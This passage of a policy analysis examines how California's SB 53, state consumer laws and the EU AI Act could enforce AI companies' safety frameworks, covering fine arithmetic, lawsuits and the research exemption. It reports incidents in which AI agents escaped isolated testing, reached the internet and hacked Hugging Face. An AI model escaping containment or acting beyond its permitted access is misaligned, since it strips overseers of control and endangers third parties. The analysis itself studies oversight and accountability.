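Under SB 53, the company would still be $39 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught and had to pay the largest possible fine for one violation. California could make the company lose money only by proving more than 40 separate violations. The law doesn't specify whether a month without a required safeguard, for example, counts as one violation or 30, and no court appears to have decided this.

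The maximum European fine could deter the breach even if regulators usually failed to notice it. If they detected half of these breaches, they would need to penalise only about one in 19 of those they found. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. A fine of $75 million would deter the breach only if enforcement were far more reliable than it has been for any AI code so far.

If a company had a 50% chance of escaping through a legal exemption, the chances of detection and of penalty needed to deter it at the EU maximum would each rise from 16% to about 23%. With the smaller fine, even certain detection and prosecution would no longer deter it, because the expected loss would be at most $37.5 million.

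An official finding against a company could hurt it more than the fine. In the British financial cases, companies that had harmed customers or investors lost 2.31% of their market value through damage to their reputations, which would be more than $11 billion for a company worth $500 billion. The figure comes from much smaller firms in another industry, so it is only a rough guide. SB 53's small fine might still deter a company that fears its customers would leave, but deterrence is least likely for promises that protect the general public.

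### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, as well as its own framework, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards the framework required. The allegation was an ideal test of the new law because OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording and California could ask a judge what the wording meant. By early December, the attorney general had announced no action on the allegation. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) had said more generally that his office was monitoring the industry's compliance with state laws.

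Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and others. His two claims rest on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisances, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The unfair competition claim resembles an FTC deception case because Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while missing or ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

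OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also pointed to its published investigations and new safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The older laws may expose OpenAI to larger penalties than SB 53 does. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count each deceptive communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical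 mesh, at $1,250 per communication.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would remove G, the gain in the deterrence condition. A judge could also order changes to how the company tests its models. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), says the evidence the two sides would have to exchange before a trial could provide a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could prevent that.

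Bonta's office said that the full extent of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times.

Private enforcement looks less promising. Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue, so the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a suit in September. The group says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it. That could be a serious obstacle, because California generally lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

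### Europe and the research exemption

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, after the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents but before Australia learned of the Medicare one. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received their replies on 24 November (KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026)). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month but might wait until January. The Commission publicly confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

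The companies' best defence may be that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and that many of the incidents took place during tests.

The exclusion has limits. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing their models as well as from selling them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. CBS News describes one of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident as unreleased, which implies that the other was available. An exemption for work done before release would be much harder to apply to that one.

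The Act also denies the exemption to testing "in real world conditions". A court might hesitate to apply that exclusion here, because OpenAI had intended to keep its test isolated and the agents reached the internet anyway. But if companies could use the exemption whenever their isolation failed, the Act would exempt careless testing.

A broad exemption would matter beyond these cases because developers increasingly use their strongest models internally before release. It would remove the largest available fine for some of the most dangerous work. In the deterrence condition, e could then approach one for misconduct inside the laboratory, however high the maximum penalty.

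### Do enforceable promises become thinner?

Critics of laws like SB 53 fear that a company will promise less once courts can enforce its promises. Anthropic's case is the best test of this. In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The description of the compliance framework below relies on Gallagher, who wrote for the Midas Project, a frequent critic of AI companies.

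| | Responsible Scaling Policy, December 2025 | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Anthropic's framework under SB 53 |
| Safeguards | Required at stated capability levels, with a pause if they were not ready | Risk tiers, with no binding safeguards attached |
| Cost of breaking it | Criticism | Criticism, and up to $1 million per violation |

For about two months, Anthropic had two policies for the same models, and the one that California could enforce demanded less. This fits Downs and colleagues' argument that parties choose shallower commitments when they expect to be held to them. Gallagher adds that auditors would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework because the framework was designed to be easy to meet.

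Anthropic explained the split differently, saying the voluntary policy would continue to reflect what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. A company has good reasons to be careful in a legal document, since narrowly missing an ambitious goal could bring a lawsuit. Keeping a second, more ambitious policy might be better for safety than having only the cautious one.

But the voluntary policy also became less ambitious in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, more because of its rivals than because of SB 53. Enforcement may have made the other document thinner, but the law at least sets a minimum for companies that would otherwise publish nothing. Six Seoul signatories had still published nothing by the end of 2025.

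SB 53 can also apply to a company's voluntary policy, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following its voluntary policy, California could sue. The law also defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The attorney general might argue that the voluntary policy fits this definition, though a company would reply that it had chosen another document as its framework. If the attorney general's argument succeeded, companies would have more reason to weaken their voluntary policies too.

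A better remedy would be to specify how demanding a legal framework must be. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency is not enough. Gallagher proposes borrowing from accounting, where a federal regulator oversees a private body of experts that writes the standards, so that companies do not write the rules for their own audits. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, has argued that leaving the details open is a strength because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. For the same reason, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency the right starting point.

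Ball's point is a good argument against writing a particular test into a statute. It is a weaker argument against requiring each company to attach a specific safeguard to each of its own thresholds, which the company could update as the technology changed.

### How voluntary frameworks became law

Defenders of soft law can point out that these statutes would have been much harder to pass without it. In SB 53, the California legislature observes that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently enough, and it makes the practice compulsory. Legislators could build on an existing system, and companies found it difficult to call the requirement unworkable when several already met it.

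The failure of an earlier bill supports this account. In 2024, after strong objections from the industry, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. He then commissioned expert advice, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2025), which shaped SB 53. CSIS finds that in several other states, too, modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law and more ambitious ones failed.

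Soft law may have made these statutes possible while also limiting what they required. California's legislature had been willing to pass the stricter SB 1047, so the lighter model may have helped win a reluctant governor's agreement but also narrowed the law's contents. Legislators in both California and New York dropped audits, which were not yet common practice.

Once a law exists, however, legislators can build on it. Terms.Law (2026) describes a strategy in which Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then supported stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts. According to Goryachev (2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August 2026 to make it stricter, citing its own Hugging Face incident as evidence that voluntary self-policing was insufficient. That serious accident contributed at least as much to OpenAI's change of position as the existence of a code did.

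In the Carnegie study *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later laws. They want California to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their case is reasonable for a law less than a year old, but the first voluntary codes could be defended the same way, even though no attorney general could enforce them.

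The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them. KPMG (2026) warns that the state laws may face such challenges, but suggests that together they could become a national standard in practice. According to Gallagher, the White House's proposal contained no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress adopted it unchanged, American developers might again be free to decide whether to keep their written promises.
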